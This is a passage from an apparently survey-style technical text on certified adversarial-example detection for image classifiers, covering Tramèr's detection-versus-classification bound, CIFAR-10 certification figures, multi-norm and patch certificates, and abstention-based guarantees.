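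Tramèr found this problem in a published MNIST detector. Its reported miss rate was at most 5% on adaptive attacks with L2 distortions up to 8.9, with a false positive rate of at most 20%. But 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. Attackers with that budget can submit a real digit of the other class, so the detector can do no better than chance.

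The defender could count a change as an attack only if the image still shows a truck. The detector would then have to reject altered trucks labelled "bird" while accepting real birds. To guarantee that, it would have to recognise trucks reliably where the classifier fails. Reconstruction error can't replace that ability, because the guarantee requires every large perturbation to raise the error by some minimum amount, and an autoencoder that copies the perturbation well ensures no such minimum. The calculation for MagNet only limits how much a small perturbation can raise the error.

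### Certified results for other sizes and norms

Certified detection began with fixed L-infinity limits. Wong and Kolter (2017) showed in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* that their certificate for classifiers could also work as a detector. This detector never misses an attack within the limit, but it may flag normal inputs. A later system by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), trains the classifier with an extra "abstain" class for inputs it should reject.

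Tramèr compared that system's proven results on CIFAR-10 with those of a certified classifier that had no option to reject:

| Detector's limit | Images protected by the detector | Images protected by the classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

Doubling the limit reduced the share of images the detector protected by only 5 points, but that share was barely a third to begin with. The close match between the columns fits Tramèr's proof that detection at one distance is about as hard as classification at half that distance.

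Other certificates cover several norms at once, but they are for classification. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) combines an L1 guarantee with an L-infinity guarantee to cover every norm in between. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image is safe up to 1 in L1 and 0.01 in L-infinity, the combined L2 radius is 0.1. Taken separately, the two guarantees give an L2 radius of only about 0.018. A detector could use this certificate by rejecting any input whose radius is too small in any norm, but its guarantee would still hold only up to a maximum distortion.

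Covering more norms usually means protecting fewer images. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) trains classifiers to withstand both L2 and L-infinity attacks and counts an image as unsafe if either attack succeeds. As with false positives under the OR rule, the number of unsafe images depends on how many are vulnerable to both attacks.

Some guarantees allow very large changes by limiting where they can occur. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) defines a certified image as one where the detector would flag every harmful patch of a permitted kind. *CrossCert* (2024) tests certified patch detection with squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of ImageNet images. A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 colour image can have an L2 distortion of about 55, far larger than any budget in the margin tests. These certificates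 do not cover faint changes to the whole image.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can move an image's internal features any distance, but only along randomly chosen directions. The defence labels an input only if a training example is close enough, and otherwise answers "don't know". If the classes are well separated and there are many feature dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to pass close to an example of the wrong class. Without the option to abstain, every classifier has at least one class that is vulnerable nearly half the time. The defence also fails if the attacker can choose the direction.

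*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) combines two rejection scores: the classifier's confidence and a trained estimate of whether that confidence is justified. The proof that the two scores together separate correct from incorrect predictions applies only to some inputs, including about half of the adversarial examples in one test.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest guarantee. It allows arbitrary test inputs and limits both the errors on them and the share of normal inputs rejected. The system must receive the test inputs in a batch, because an attacker who finds one misclassified input could otherwise submit it repeatedly. It looks for classifiers that agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on many inputs in the batch, then rejects the inputs on which they disagree.

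The correct labelling rule must also belong to a known family of classifiers with limited complexity, measured by the family's VC dimension, D. With n training examples and n test inputs, the error limit is roughly √(D/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For D = 100 and n = 1,000,000, this is 1%. For large neural networks, D can be in the millions, so the same n would give no useful guarantee.
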